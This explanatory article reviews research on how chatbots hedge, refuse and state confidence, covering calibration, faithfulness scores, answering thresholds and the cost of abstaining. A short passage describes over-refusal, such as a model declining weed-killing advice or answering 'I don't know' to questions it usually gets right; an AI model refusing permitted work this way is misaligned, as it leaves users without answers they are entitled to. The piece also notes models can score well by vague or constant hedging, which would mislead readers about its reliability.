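# How chatbots express uncertainty by hedging and refusing, and why this is hard to control

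## Hedges, refusals and confidence scores

A chatbot answers typed questions in ordinary prose, using a large language model, a system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots make mistakes, often in fluent and confident sentences, so it helps if they can express doubt. They mostly have to do this through wording rather than with numbers like those in a weather forecast, and the two main ways are hedges and refusals. A hedge is wording that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". A refusal is any response in which the chatbot declines to answer, whatever the reason.

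Suppose someone asks a small model "When was Barack Obama born?", a question that Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, use as an example. The model's answer is 1961. Put the same question to it twenty more times, and twelve of the new answers agree with 1961 while eight give some other year. The share that agrees, 0.6, is an estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence, meaning how strongly the model favours that answer. It could respond in any of these ways:

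- "Barack Obama was born in 1961."
- "Barack Obama was born in 1961 (confidence: 60%)."
- "I think Barack Obama was born in 1961, but I'm not sure."
- "I don't know."

The flat answer gives the reader the right year but doesn't show that eight of the twenty repeats gave other answers. The percentage shows how much doubt there is, but not which other years were likely or whether the model's percentages have been reliable in the past. The hedged answer expresses doubt in everyday words but doesn't show how much, since the same sentence could express a confidence of 0.3. "I don't know" keeps a wrong year from reaching the reader, but here it withholds the right one. It also reads the same whether one answer was more likely than the rest or none was.

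The 0.6 measures how often the model repeats an answer when asked again. It can't yet be read as a 60% chance of being right, because a model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it twenty times out of twenty.

### How a model comes by its wording

No fixed rule inside the model picks among those four responses. Training shapes the choice, in stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. It picks up grammar, facts, and how people write when they are sure and when they aren't. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model at this stage should spell correctly but may still invent a date to complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" if that birthday never appeared in its training text.

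Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further to change its behaviour, usually on example responses. Most chatbots have been fine-tuned to follow instructions. A developer who wants a chatbot to hedge more can add examples that contain hedges.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses with higher rewards. If the procedure rewards only correct answers, the model can get a reward by guessing but never by saying "I don't know".

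A system prompt is a set of instructions, such as "say so when you are unsure", that a developer or deploying company places before the user's messages. It doesn't change the model itself, so its effect depends on how the model was trained to respond to instructions.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The most direct way to get a confidence score from a model uses word probabilities. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers then score low merely because they are long. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) correct for this by taking the *n*th root of the product, where *n* is the number of tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities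 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a joint probability of 0.36 and a score of about 0.71.

Calculating a confidence score from the probabilities a model assigns to its words takes little compute, because it requires only one answer. But many commercial services don't reveal those probabilities, and the score applies to the exact wording rather than the claim the reader cares about. For example, the probability of a single fact may be split among "1961", "August 1961" and "in 1961".

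Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids that problem, because a judge (usually another language model) decides whether two answers contradict each other, however they are phrased. The method requires twenty extra answers, but it can reveal doubt that no single answer shows. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, though each looked like a plain fact on its own.

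The third method is to ask the model how confident it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) contains the model's earlier answer and a list of ten labels, each tied to a range of probabilities, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). A confidence of 0.6 falls on the border between "Better than even" and "Likely". With other prompts, the model is asked for a percentage.

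Any chatbot can be asked for a confidence score, but the "60%" it gives is generated text, which the model learned to write the same way it learned to write everything else. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, but not how often they turn out to be right. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write percentages such as "61%", and cites later results suggesting that written scores imitate language in the training data. In small models, the scores can be close to useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether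 they are right or wrong.

In at least one model, the written confidence rating draws on some evaluation of the answer that takes place before anyone asks for a rating. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, at the position just after its answer. The model reads from left to right, so activity at that position can't depend on a later request for a rating. They took this activity from a question on which the model had stated low confidence and transplanted it into one on which it had stated high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The activity also accounted for differences in stated confidence that word probabilities did not.

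The two findings are compatible if models can evaluate their answers internally but are bad at putting that evaluation into words, which is a separate learned skill. In the small models too, simple classifiers that read internal activity could partly separate right answers from wrong ones, on the same questions where the models' stated confidence scores hardly could.

### Calibration and discrimination

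A confidence score can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is how well a confidence signal separates correct answers from wrong ones.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show that confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated because its stated confidence matches its accuracy. But the 60 right answers and the 40 wrong ones have the same score, so the score doesn't help a user decide which to believe.

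A second model might also get 60 right, but give a score of 0.9 to 50 of its answers and 0.3 to the other 50. If 45 of the first 50 and 15 of the other 50 are right, this model is also perfectly calibrated, and a reader can use its scores to tell which answers are more likely to be right.

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. Both models score zero, the best possible score. Researchers commonly measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model with a constant score of 0.6 gets an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the second model gets about 0.81. Halving all the second model's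 scores would make its calibration much worse but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the answers would stay in the same order.

The ranking of these signals depends on how they are measured. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested four of them on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Word probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, hedges converted into probabilities, and written percentages. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on a harder set of questions in English and found that hedges did better than word probabilities. The results may conflict because the studies computed word probabilities differently. Terranova and colleagues compared only the options A to D, while Tao and colleagues averaged over the whole response. In both studies, hedges did better than written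 percentages.

### What a hedge does

The linguistic study of hedges goes back to Lakoff's *Hedges* (1973). Lakoff objected to the "convenient fiction" that sentences of ordinary language are either true or false. Many are true to a degree, and some words adjust the degree. For example, "a whale is a fish" is false, but "loosely speaking, a whale is a fish" is more defensible because "loosely speaking" relaxes the criteria for being a fish.

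Other hedges weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing its content, and these are the ones that matter for how chatbots express doubt. *Hedged testimony*, a philosophical essay, contrasts "The corgi splooted" with "The corgi splooted, I think". Both describe a dog lying flat with its legs stretched out behind it, but the second speaker is less committed to the claim.

People also hedge when they have no doubt. Someone who is certain that a colour is ugly may say "That might not be the best colour for the kitchen" to be polite. "I might, I'll have to see" is a familiar way to turn down an invitation, and "Some people had concerns" lets the speaker avoid naming the people or the concerns. The essay notes that in some settings linguists have measured a hedge every fifteen seconds. The human writing used to train a model therefore contains many hedges that reflect manners or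 evasion, so when the model writes "you might want to restart the computer", this is weak evidence that it has any doubts about the advice.

"I don't know" is a refusal when it stands alone, but a hedge when an answer follows it, as in "I don't know, 1961?"

Comparing hedges with confidence requires a measure of how sure a sentence sounds. Yona and colleagues use decisiveness, which they define as how likely a claim seems to be true, judged only from its wording. Each claim has its own decisiveness, so one response can mix levels. If a model states flatly that Obama is a politician but puts "I think" before his year of birth, the first claim is decisive and the second much less so. Decisiveness also depends partly on the reader, because people differ over how likely "probably" is. Faithfulness is agreement between a claim's decisiveness and the model's intrinsic confidence in it, and it can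 be calculated from the gap between the two.

Besides using hedging words, a model can sound less sure by naming two alternatives or giving a vaguer answer, such as "in the early 1960s". The survey of foundation models lists added detail, backstory and claims of expertise as implicit markers of confidence.

Unlike a confidence score, a hedge in words can give the reason for the doubt ("sources disagree about this"). It also sounds more like something a person would write. Honest numbers can lead to sentences like "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th," an example from Kalai and colleagues.

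Hedging also affects whether an error counts as a hallucination, meaning a plausible false statement presented as fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each invented a different answer, such as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Yona and colleagues would count a wrong answer like "I think it was 1962, but I'm not sure" as an error but not a hallucination, because it warns the reader. Putting the same warning on every answer wouldn't solve the problem, because, like a constant confidence score of 0.6, it wouldn't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

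### Cannot and should not

A model abstains when it refuses to answer because it lacks the knowledge or confidence, whereas it gives a safety refusal because the developer's rules forbid the answer. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) makes the same distinction and divides the two kinds of refusal into 16 categories.

Refusals from a chatbot that doesn't know the answer can look much like refusals from one that shouldn't give it. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built pairs of questions from shared templates, such as a request for somebody's phone number. A fictional person has no number to know, while a real person's private number is something the model should withhold even if it could produce it. "I can't help with that" would fit both cases and leave the asker unsure whether to look elsewhere or stop asking.

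*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each of three reasons a chatbot might decline to answer. "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" is about a book that doesn't exist. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock conflicts with safety rules. "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. Knowing more about cinema wouldn't settle which one the user meant, but asking the user would. The paper calls all three cases abstention, as does *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field. A narrower use of the word separates not knowing the answer from not being allowed to give it, and ambiguous questions don't fit neatly into either category.

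Over-refusal is declining questions that the model could and should have answered. A model may do this on safety grounds, such as when it declines to explain how to kill weeds because the request contains the word "kill". It may also do this on grounds of uncertainty, such as when it responds "I don't know" to a question that it gets right on nineteen tries out of twenty.

### The answering threshold

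When should a model abstain? The answer depends on what a mistake costs. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an error cost *L* points, and an abstention earn 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then answering earns on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means *p* − *L* + *pL* > 0, or *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*. Dividing by 1 + *L* gives

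*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, the probability of being right above which answering is better than abstaining. If errors carry no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 0.5, a penalty of 3 to 0.75 and a penalty of 9 to 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also give an equivalent version in which errors earn nothing and abstaining earns partial credit. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

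If the model really has a 0.6 chance of being right on the earlier question about Obama, it should answer when *L* = 1, for an average gain of 0.2 points. When *L* = 3, it should abstain, since answering would lose 0.6 points on average.

The threshold also shows how better discrimination can give a model more points than another with the same accuracy and calibration. At *L* = 3, the model that gives every answer a score of 0.6 must abstain on all 100 questions and gets 0 points. If it answered them all, it would get 60 − 120 = −60. The model whose scores are 0.9 and 0.3 answers only the fifty questions on which it is confident. It gets 45 right and 5 wrong, for a total of 45 − 15 = 30 points.

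The derivation can't supply a value for *L*. Kalai and colleagues observe that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. The same question may also matter little to one person and be urgent for another. They note that OpenAI's guidance for its own models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. In an earlier paper, they proposed adding the threshold to the question, with an instruction beginning "Answer only if you are > *t* confident", so that the model has a stated standard to meet.

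The scoring has no category for hedged answers such as "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure". If the reader takes the hedge seriously and checks the date, a wrong answer does less harm than it would without the hedge, so the chatbot needs less confidence to justify giving it. The hedge does not reduce the harm if the reader overlooks it.

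## Whether hedges match the model's own confidence

A hedge can show a reader which answers to check only if it appears on the ones the model is less sure of. In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed a way to measure this, and most later studies use their measure or a variant of it. For each claim in a response, it takes the gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and then averages the gaps:

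faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts, so a model loses points both for hedging a claim it repeats every time and for flatly stating one it often changes.

### Scoring a single answer

In the Obama example, eight of the twenty repeated answers contradict "1961", so confidence is 0.6. Yona and colleagues used a second model, Google's Gemini Ultra, to judge which answers contradicted the first. The same judge scored decisiveness, using a prompt that contained a few rated examples. Suppose that it rates the two hedges below at 0.5 and 0.1:

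| Answer | Decisiveness | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack Obama was born in 1961." | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure." | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "This is a wild guess, but maybe 1961." | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The heaviest hedge scores lower than no hedge. If the second response also stated without hedging that Obama is a politician, and all twenty repeats were consistent with that, the two gaps would be 0 and 0.1 and the response would score 0.95.

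Because confidence depends on contradictions, a model can also earn a high score by being vague. If all eight other years fall in the 1960s, none of them contradicts "in the 1960s". Confidence in that answer is then 1, and the model can state it without hedging and without lowering its score.

The judge is the weak point of the method. Yona and colleagues checked its decisiveness scores against a survey in which people had assigned probabilities to phrases such as "highly likely", and the two mostly agreed. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, objected that the survey covered only 18 phrases. They gathered human ratings of 10,000 hedged sentences written by four chatbots, removed outliers, and kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. On these sentences, the 2024 prompt with GPT-5 as judge had a root-mean-square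 error of about 17 points out of 100 against the average human rating. A small model that they trained for the task had an error of about 7, though it had the advantage of learning from sentences of the same kind. Still, 17 points is more than the difference between most models' faithfulness scores, so the judge's errors could distort comparisons between models unless they cancel out over many answers.

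One of the rated examples in a later version of the prompt seems to be wrong. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) print a sentence that begins "There's little chance that anyone other than" and names a novelist as the director of a film. It is rated 0.129, although it means that the novelist almost certainly directed the film. Their judge's ratings still correlated well with people's on short answers (0.88), but less well on longer texts (0.63).

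Refusals don't fit on the scale. Gani and colleagues' prompt gives the maximum decisiveness to a response that avoids the question, so "not enough information" scores 1.0. Tao and colleagues told their raters to give refusals a 0. Both choices make some sense, since "I don't know" is a firm statement about the model but doesn't commit it to an answer. Yona and colleagues left refusals out, so a model gets no credit for declining exactly the questions it is unsure about.

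### What the 2024 tests found

A plain average of faithfulness over many questions depends on how confident a model usually is. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1 and its score equals its average confidence, so an average confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.9. To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence, averaged the scores within each band, and averaged the ten results with equal weight. With this method, a model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest band and 0.95 in the highest, for an overall score of 0.5.

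They tested three sizes of Google's Gemini and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The questions came from PopQA, which asks about often obscure people and works, and from Natural Questions, which contains real search queries. When told only to answer in one full sentence, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. None of them hedged, although no model's average confidence on PopQA exceeded 0.8. When a model never hedges, the formula gives a score near 0.5 whatever the model's confidence.

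Yona and colleagues then told the models to hedge when uncertain. Gemini Ultra's score rose to 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study, but reached only 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding four sample answers, two confident and two hedged, raised GPT-4's PopQA score from 0.58 to 0.63 but brought Gemini Ultra's back down to 0.53. The instruction to hedge also raised the share of refusals from 1% to 10%. Even for two of the best combinations of model and prompt, decisiveness was only weakly linked to confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and flatly stated others that they often changed. *MetaFaith* (2025) found much the same in later models, which scored near or below 0.5 unless a prompt asked them to express uncertainty.

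### Why a constant hedge scores 0.75

The formula has a weakness that affects how to read all these numbers. Suppose a model words every claim with the same decisiveness *d*, while its confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average gap is then

(*d*² + (1 − *d*)²) / 2.

A model that never hedges (*d* = 1) has an average gap of 0.5 and a faithfulness score of 0.5. At *d* = 0.5, the average gap is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. A model that put "it's about fifty-fifty, but" in front of every answer would score higher than every result from 2024, even though readers couldn't use its hedges to decide which answers to doubt. Calibration has the same defect, since a constant confidence score of 0.6 can be perfectly calibrated.

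Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline for two strategies that ignore confidence: always answering decisively, and answering at a random level of decisiveness. This is right for the first strategy, and for the second if the wording jumps at random between the two extremes. But if decisiveness is spread evenly over the scale, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence is one third, and the score is 0.67. Wording unrelated to confidence can score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75, so only a score above 0.75 requires some link between the two.

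Later papers have kept the 0.5 baseline. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes 0.5 as the result when decisiveness and confidence are uncorrelated. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) associates it with "random or constant" expressed confidence. Yona and colleagues (2026) report that current leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, and conclude that the models' wording is only weakly aligned with their confidence. That may overstate the alignment, because wording with no link to confidence could produce every score in that range.

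Liu and colleagues corrected a different problem. If a model's confidence never falls below 0.6, the lower bands are empty, and researchers have to fill them with an arbitrary value such as 0.5. Their revised measure averages only over the range of confidence the model shows, which makes constant wording score even better. Over a range from 0.6 to 1.0, a model with a constant decisiveness of 0.8 scores 0.9, and one that never hedges scores 0.8.

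The new measure can raise scores considerably. With a prompt that asked for precise hedging, GPT-5 scored 0.51 on the old measure and 0.61 on the new one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.54 to 0.70 on the same answers. Giving mostly answers without hedges would produce a rise of that size if the model's confidence rarely fell below 0.4. Scores well above 0.75 on the old measure are better evidence that hedges match confidence. Two small models reached 0.83 and 0.84 on that measure after Liu and colleagues trained them for faithfulness and used another model to add the hedges.

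A simple further check is to correlate decisiveness with confidence, because constant wording cannot correlate with anything. Gani and colleagues did this for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They scored each step of the working with the revised measure and estimated confidence in several ways, including having the model rewrite a step ten times from the same starting point and counting how many versions agreed with the original. With this estimate, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Alibaba's QwQ-32B had seemingly good scores of 0.66 and 0.67. But the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence, averaged over the models and tasks in the study, was only 0.10 for whole pieces of working and 0.16 for single steps.

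A second estimate of confidence, based on word probabilities, gave faithfulness scores of 0.78 and 0.76 for the same two models and a correlation of 0.63 for whole pieces of working. It differs from the estimate based on agreement among repeated attempts because word probabilities depend partly on how predictable the phrasing is, so they are more closely tied to the wording. A claim that a model's hedges are faithful therefore needs to specify which kind of confidence they match.

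Gani and colleagues also found a case where hedging increased without a matching increase in doubt. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, with a version fine-tuned by other researchers on long worked solutions in mathematics and science. On graduate-level questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58 as the model's working filled with hesitation and self-correction. A confidence estimate based on the model's internal activity barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.93, and faithfulness fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The original model's 0.88 isn't strong evidence of faithful hedging, since a highly confident model that almost never hedges could get the same score.

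*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report three things together: whether the confidence expressed in a model's wording rises and falls with its internal confidence, how close the two are in value, and how well the expressed confidence matches accuracy. The faithfulness score measures only the second.

### Hedges as a guide to right and wrong answers

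Faithfulness compares a hedge with what the model would say if asked again, but a reader usually wants to know whether the answer is right. To test hedges against correctness directly, Tao and colleagues used their small model to convert each hedged answer into a confidence score, then measured the scores' calibration and discrimination. The table gives discrimination (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance) on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult short factual questions.

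| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

When asked a plain question, most models used wording that barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding one instruction helped some of them considerably. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, improved its score for separating right from wrong answers from 0.62 to 0.82, and its calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.20. GPT-5 hardly changed. Its written percentages tracked its accuracy much better than its hedges did, so it had some usable information about its own accuracy that didn't show in its wording. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative, but its percentages were no better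 than chance.

Tao and colleagues present this as a correction to the 2024 finding that prompts don't produce reliable hedges, but differences between the studies make the two results easier to reconcile. The later study tested newer models and compared hedges with correctness rather than with repeated answers. It also counted refusals as answers with a confidence of 0 when calculating AUROC. If the instruction makes a model say "I don't know" where it would have been wrong, its AUROC goes up even if its remaining hedges are no better than before. Tao and colleagues left refusals out when calculating calibration, so scoring them as 0 can't explain the improvement in Claude Sonnet 4's calibration. The study doesn't separate the effect of hedges on AUROC from that of refusals.

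Terranova and colleagues later made a similar comparison in their seven-language study, which covered 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They treated each hedge as a range of confidence rather than a single number. About ten people per language read each hedged sentence and gave the lowest and highest confidence it could express. The researchers then fitted a probability curve to those ranges.

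On multiple-choice questions, word probabilities were better calibrated than hedges, but asking for a hedge seemed to worsen their calibration. Their calibration error averaged 0.11 when the model only chose an option, and 0.28 when the prompt also asked it to express its confidence and gave examples. Some of the expressed confidence was also too low to make sense. With four options, a model should give its preferred answer at least a 25% chance of being right, but hedges and written percentages sometimes expressed less.

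When the researchers removed the answer options and let the models reply freely, the order reversed. Hedges were now better calibrated than word probabilities, with an error of 0.49 compared with 0.54. This supports the idea that earlier studies disagreed about the two signals because they calculated word probabilities differently. Hedges were still poorly calibrated, since an error of 0.49 means that expressed confidence and accuracy differed by about half the scale on average. The free-reply test covered only a few models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

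Calibration, averaged over all the signals, was best in English. The difference was statistically significant for every other language except French, and language still mattered after the researchers controlled for models' lower accuracy outside English. Testing only in English may therefore overstate how well calibrated a chatbot's expressions of confidence are for many of its users.

### Could a reader decode a model's private code?

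All these scores rely on how people read a hedge, but a model might use hedges consistently in its own way. Suppose it wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 0.9 and "probably" whenever it was about 0.6. People would misread both words, and the model's faithfulness score would be poor. But a person or program with a table of what each word meant for that model could translate its hedges back into confidence.

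Such a table would work only if each word kept its meaning from one task to another and different words had different meanings. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested both conditions on 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they calculated the "marker internal confidence", which is the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where the hedge appears. If "I think" appeared in forty sentences and the model's confidence in them averaged 0.75, the table's entry for "I think" would be 0.75. Sentences without a hedge had their own entry.

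The tables worked fairly well on new questions from the same set, missing the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied a table to a different set, the errors grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, which is enough to confuse an answer the model gives half the time with one it gives three times out of four.

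Part of the reason is that models used the same word with higher confidence on easier material. For several models, the confidence behind a given hedge correlated with accuracy across the sets of questions (above 0.6). A table would have to account for the task's difficulty, which someone reading a chatbot's answer often doesn't know.

The second condition failed more clearly. The entries within each table were close together, with a standard deviation of only 8% to 29% of their average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the 8% figure, so if its entries averaged 0.8, most would lie within about 0.06 of that average. This makes its low error of 0.12 on unfamiliar questions less impressive, because a table whose entries are nearly the same transfers easily to a new task but provides little information.

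The order of the hedges seemed more stable, but much of that stability came from the sentences without hedges. For most models, a hedge that went with high confidence on one set of questions also did so on others, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 or more. When Liu and Cohan removed the sentences without hedges, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B was an exception and stayed at 0.78. For most of the others, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains, so a reader would lose little by treating "probably", "I think" and "possibly" as the same warning.

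Liu and Cohan also found that the gap between how people would read a hedge and the model's own confidence was widest for hedges that models used when their confidence was high. They suggest that models may use these hedges automatically, whatever their confidence, and that hedges used at low internal confidence are more likely to reflect real doubt. Earlier work had found that prompts stressing a model's insight into its own confidence improved faithfulness, but such prompts didn't make the hedges easier to interpret. In the four models that Liu and Cohan tested with such a prompt, the meanings of different hedges became more similar.

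### Finding words for a known probability

A model can produce an unfaithful hedge because it lacks a usable estimate of its confidence, or because it picks the wrong words for the estimate it has. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested only the choice of words. They gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, supposedly from another prediction system, each for an event such as a catastrophic flood next year. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, based on how tightly the 100 numbers clustered. A score between 0 and 1 measured whether stronger phrases went with higher values, with a penalty for phrases the model never used.

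For likelihood, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and used the same phrase every time it was given the same numbers. Its choices were close to the meanings experts give these phrases, with an average error of 0.08. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78, and most of the smaller models did much worse.

No model scored above 0.40 for the certainty of the prediction, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were. Giving them the most likely value and a measure of the clustering directly didn't help, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble choosing words rather than doing the statistics. The test may also account for some of the difficulty. Even the most loosely clustered lists came from distributions with a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" was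 never a natural description, but a model lost points for not using it. When the researchers rescored the answers using the variance of each distribution, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

The likelihood result is more relevant to ordinary hedging, where a model has to express something like "60% likely to be right". GPT-5.4 can match a probability to a suitable phrase when it is given both the numbers and a list of phrases. If a model with that ability gives an answer only 60% of the time but still states it without hedging, the reason is probably not a lack of vocabulary. Its confidence estimate may not be available when it generates the answer, or its training may have made unhedged answers the default.

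## What is lost by declining when unsure

If hedges are a poor guide to which answers need checking, a developer might prefer a chatbot to withhold its doubtful answers, but doubtful answers are often right. In the earlier example, the model that scores every answer 0.6 has to abstain on all 100 questions at a threshold of 0.75, so it withholds 60 correct answers along with the 40 errors.

The number of correct answers withheld depends on discrimination. The model with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 is just as accurate and well calibrated, but it withholds only 15 correct answers.

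Better calibration can't reduce this loss. If a developer rescales the scores but keeps the answers in the same order, a threshold rescaled in the same way lets through the same answers. Calibration does help a developer choose the threshold, because a cutoff of 75% accuracy can be set at a score of 0.75 only if answers with that score are right 75% of the time. But the number of correct answers lost in reaching a given number of errors depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

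### A simulation of the cost

Yona and colleagues (2026) estimated this loss, which they call a "utility tax". They simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drew confidence scores for the right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble those of real models. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect, so that any loss would come from the overlap. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination.

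Finally, they raised the threshold and counted the answers that remained. Cutting errors from 25% of questions to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They also give the loss for better discrimination. Per 100 questions, the figures work out as follows:

| Strategy | Correct answers withheld | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0% | 75 | 25 |
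| Abstain, AUROC 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 |
| Abstain, AUROC 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 5 |
| Abstain, AUROC 0.95 | under 5% | more than 71 | 5 |

The 5% target counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model answers only 41 of every 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, so about 12% of the answers a user sees are errors. The distributions in the paper's appendix imply that reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would eliminate about 97% of the correct answers.

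At an AUROC of 0.71, the model withholds 39 correct answers to prevent 20 errors, which is worthwhile only if *L*, the penalty for an error, is about 2 or more.

Real models usually can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain without withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found AUROCs clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. One method, based on agreement in meaning among repeated answers, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. These models are old, but the best hedges in Tao and colleagues' later tests scored 0.81 and 0.82, which is in the same range.

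Because AUROC is a summary, two signals with the same value can lose different numbers of correct answers at a strict error target. One may separate right from wrong answers poorly mainly at high confidence, and the other mainly at low confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of correct answers against errors. They also ask researchers to claim an improvement only when a method gives more correct answers at the same error rate, since anyone can reduce errors by raising the threshold.

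### How two benchmarks score refusals

Two benchmarks of factual knowledge account for refusals but create very different incentives. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates, questions with unreliable answers and some that were too easy. A typical question asks for the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. The model must answer from memory, and a second model grades the response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

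The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. With *C* correct answers, *A* attempts and *N* questions, it simplifies to

F1 = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*).

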